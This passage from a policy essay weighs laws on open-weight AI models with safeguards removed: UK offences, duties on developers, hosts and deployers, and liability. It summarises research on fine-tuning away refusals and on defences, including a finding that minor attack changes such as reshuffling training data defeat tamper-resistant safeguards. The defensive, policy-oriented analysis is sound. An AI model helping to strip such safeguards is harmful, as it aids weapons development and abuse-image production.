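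The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but the offence did not come into force then. Under *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 255*, most of the Act starts on dates that ministers set by regulation. The first regulations brought only certain provisions into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August, the official text still marked the offence as not in force, so it is too early to know whether the ban works. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on separate offences covering tools that make fake nude images.

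The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who adapt a model specifically to make abuse images. A person has a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what a model was for. The intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom and people working to prevent or investigate crime also have a defence.

Safety testers need separate permission. The UK government explains in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that developers could not check whether their models would produce abuse images, because creating one during a test was a crime. Another part of the legislation lets ministers authorise organisations to do this testing. The AI Security Institute, which helped shape it, says strict conditions will apply. A US ban on removing safeguards would need a similar exception from the start.

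The British offence is a good precedent for banning models adapted for one clearly criminal purpose. Congress could similarly ban adapting a model to help people build biological weapons. Extending the idea to hacking would be much harder, because security firms lawfully build exploits, whereas almost nobody has a lawful reason to make abuse images. An offence based on purpose would also miss most models with their safeguards removed, because a model that merely answers every question is not adapted for any particular crime.

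### Making the original maker answer for easy conversion

California has tried to reduce machine-gun conversions by restricting which pistols dealers can sell. AB 1127, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, bars licensed dealers from selling certain semi-automatic pistols from 1 July 2026. The ban covers pistols with a particular kind of trigger bar if a person can convert them by hand or with common household tools, just by replacing a plate at the back of the slide with a conversion part. This includes most Glock pistols and their imitators. The law places the duty on dealers, although only the manufacturer can redesign the gun.

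Gun-rights groups, including the National Rifle Association, sued within days. In *Jaymes v. Bonta*, they argue that the law bans some of the country's most popular handguns, and that the Second Amendment protects them because law-abiding people commonly own them. The state can reasonably reply that buyers can still get other pistols, or the same kind with a safer design. A court would have to decide whether the law regulates a design feature or bans a class of guns.

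Within weeks of the signing, Glock announced it would discontinue many of its models and introduce a redesigned series. Glock called this a commercial decision, but the timing suggests that legal pressure contributed. Licensing gunsmiths could not have had that effect. It will take longer to find out whether fewer people convert pistols, because a new design does not change the millions already sold and makers of conversion parts can adapt.

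The law could likewise require an AI developer to make its model harder to convert before releasing it. Williams and colleagues list possible duties for original developers, but warn that many would be impractical for open models. The table applies some of their examples to a closed model that customers can fine-tune on the developer's servers, and to a released model.

| Duty on the original developer | Closed model with a fine-tuning service | Released model |
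|---|---|---|
| Test the effects of likely modifications | Practical | Practical, but only before release |
| State which modifications are unsafe | Practical, and the developer can enforce it | Practical, but hard to enforce |
| Check who modifies the model | Practical | Possible at the first download, but not for later copies |
| Limit the computing used for fine-tuning | Practical | Impractical |
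| Monitor fine-tuning and withdraw access | Practical, though covert training can evade it | Impractical |

Nearly all the duties that remain practical for a released model apply before release. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that released weights are hard to monitor, and encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

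Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can try to make the most dangerous version of the model it can, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This test helps the developer judge whether the release would be dangerous if modifiers removed the model's safeguards. The test doesn't make the model safer, so a law would also have to specify which results should stop a release. The results can also become outdated, because modifiers may later find better training methods or connect the model to better tools.

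Another option is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using automatic filters to remove text about biological threats from some of the training data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

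The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as a hostile modifier might. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That is 30 times the 10 million tokens in the earlier example of fine-tuning to remove refusals. Safeguards added after the original training had lasted less than a tenth as long.

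Unlike safety training, filtering dangerous material out of the training data reduces how much dangerous knowledge a model learns. A modifier can still remove a filtered model's refusals, but to restore the missing knowledge, they have to find the material and train the model on it. This takes more data, computing power and expertise than removing refusals.

The result has serious limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or a search tool supplied it. The models were also tiny compared with GLM-5.3, and a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The tests measured the ability to cause harm only indirectly, through multiple-choice questions and similar measures. The approach suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens but cannot remove computer code without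 ruining the model's ability to program.

Results from other groups are less striking. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that filtering a model's training data had cut by a third its advantage over random guessing on questions about dangerous weapons. That is worthwhile, but most of the measured knowledge remains. Removing more text might reduce it further, but would also remove more legitimate science.

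In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested a newer method. During training, they steered what a model learned about a chosen subject into a designated group of weights, then set those weights to zero. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did for a model treated with an existing method after training. The newer method also copes better when filters mislabel some of the text. A developer might be able to release the version without the dangerous knowledge and keep the complete model for approved scientists. But the largest model tested had only 254 million weights, so the method may not work on frontier models.

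Developers can also try to make safeguards resist *tampering*, meaning deliberate changes to the weights. One method repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the model to make the attack less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that its version of this method withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then showed that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training data differently, could defeat such safeguards.

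Filtering is therefore the most promising of these measures for biology. Developers do not yet know how to make refusals permanent, so they could not meet a duty to do so. A regulator could reasonably require worst-case testing now, and filtering where the test showed a serious biological risk. It should not prescribe a particular tamper-resistance method, because one that works against known attacks may fail against new ones.

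The main objection to these duties is that they make one company responsible for what others do to its product. Williams and colleagues expect original developers to miss some risky modifications, and worry that developers might respond by restricting harmless ones. A developer facing heavy penalties might stop releasing weights, which would hurt the researchers and small companies that depend on them. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent was prohibited from doing, unless the law treated the two as one developer.

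Özcan and colleagues propose making a model's degree of openness depend on evidence of its safety. A developer might restrict access to the model's weights until it could show that the risks were manageable. This is more flexible than a ban, but it would still require Chinese developers to cooperate or US hosts to refuse their models.

### Duties on hosts, cloud services and deployers

EU rules on explosives precursors regulate the supply of some ordinary chemicals that people can use to make bombs. Suppliers must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions, as Williams and colleagues explain. This works because most bomb-makers have to buy the chemicals from somebody. Altered models also reach most users through an intermediary, and a regulator can find Hugging Face much more easily than the people behind more than 1,000 accounts.

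Hugging Face already has a policy against models designed for hacking, though it has enforced it unevenly. It also lets publishers require users to identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading a model, but the publisher usually decides whether to do so.

Civitai, a site that hosts image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Businesses that serve a host can therefore change its policy quickly without a new law. But relying on them is dangerous because a payment company does not have to publish a standard or hear an appeal, and it may prefer to drop a lawful service that looks risky.

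A law could instead require anyone hosting versions of highly capable models that have had their safeguards removed to verify the publisher's identity, record the original model and take the files down promptly when a regulator orders it. Small models could be exempt. Hosts would need a way to recognise the covered models, but they could start by comparing new uploads with the most capable originals.

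Under the British offence, an internet service that stores an illegal image model for a user is not guilty if it did not know what the model was and promptly removed it or blocked access after finding out. This is fair to hosts that store millions of files they have not examined. But it also gives them a reason not to examine them, so a US law might add a duty to test a small number of high-risk models.

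Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from civil liability for material that users post, but it does not block federal criminal prosecutions. Congress could therefore make it a crime for a host to knowingly keep a prohibited model online. A law that let victims sue hosts would probably need an exception to Section 230. Hosts would also raise the same free-speech objections as publishers, and a cautious host might delete lawful research.

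Cloud companies know who pays for chips, but they usually cannot tell whether a customer is removing a model's refusals or adapting it for customer service. Safety removal costs so little that it would not stand out on a bill. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. Identity checks would help investigators after an attack, but the reporting rule, like compute thresholds, would miss safety removal because it uses too little computing.

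A cloud company has more influence over someone who runs a very large altered model for many users, because that person needs expensive chips every day. The company could suspend such a customer after a complaint or a court order. It can't do this to someone who runs a small model on a laptop. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

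A *deployer* is a person or organisation that puts a model to use in a product or service. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in his essay *Responsibility follows control* that much of the danger depends on what a deployer allows a model to do. For example, a model can write a command to delete a database, but the command only runs if someone has given the software access. The deployer decides whether a person must approve the action first and whether anyone can reverse it.

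Buytaert would give model creators duties on testing and release, hosts duties on a model's origin and file integrity, and product builders duties on permissions. Users would answer for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where the law regulates carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol. He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to.

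His list of duties includes no separate duty for the person who alters a model, even though that person controls whether the altered version still refuses dangerous requests. By his own principle, someone who deliberately removes safeguards and publishes the result should answer for that choice. The omission matters less for a harmless adaptation, because the company that deploys the model can test it before giving it access to anything important.

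Duties on deployers are useful against accidents. A bank that unknowingly uses an altered model can reduce the damage with access controls and human approval. But an attacker deploys the model himself and will give it whatever access helps the attack. Only his targets' defences and the model's own limits would constrain him.

If the aim is to make dangerous altered models harder to find, a new duty would best be placed on the companies that host them. A regulator could enforce it against a few established companies without having to identify thousands of pseudonymous publishers. Some of these models would still circulate, since users can turn to foreign sites or share files directly.

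### Civil liability

People harmed by a fine-tuned model can sometimes sue under existing law. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, generally requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. A company that fine-tuned a medical model, skipped basic tests and sold it to a hospital could be liable if the model's bad advice injured a patient. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier who adapts a model to one field may foresee its risks better than the original developer.

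Liability also covers dangers lawmakers have not thought of, and it places little burden on careful modifiers if no harm occurs. Government guidance could make liability more predictable by describing what a reasonable modifier does. Williams and colleagues suggest advising modifiers to update a model's documentation, report incidents and assess any change they suspect has increased the risk. A court could then consider a modifier's failure to follow that advice.

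Liability works much less well for a published model with its safeguards removed. Suppose a criminal uses one to attack a hospital, which loses $5 million. To win a lawsuit, the hospital would have to learn which model the criminal used, identify who altered it and prove that the alteration made a difference. It might be unable to prove this if the criminal could have got the same help from an unaltered GLM-5.3. Even if the hospital won, an amateur publisher would be unlikely to have $5 million.

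Lawmakers could make the case easier to prove. Williams and colleagues mention a presumption of responsibility, which might require a modifier who removed the safeguards to show that the removal did not contribute to the harm. That would help only a victim who had already traced the model to its publisher. An original developer might also use a contract to require a business customer to cover any claims that result from the customer's modifications, although such a promise is worth little from an anonymous user.

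Gun law shows how far legislators can limit this kind of liability. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Its exceptions include cases where a company knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns. Chicago sued Glock in 2024, and Minnesota and New Jersey later sued too, arguing that the company knew how easily people could convert its pistols and did not change the design.

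AI developers do not appear to have comparable federal protection from lawsuits, though the Manhattan Institute wants a safe harbour for those that release open weights. If Congress created one, it could require worst-case testing before release as a condition and exclude people who deliberately remove safeguards. This would give developers a financial reason to test, even without a licence or an approval process. The protection would matter more to companies with enough money to be worth suing than to a hobbyist who publishes under a pseudonym.
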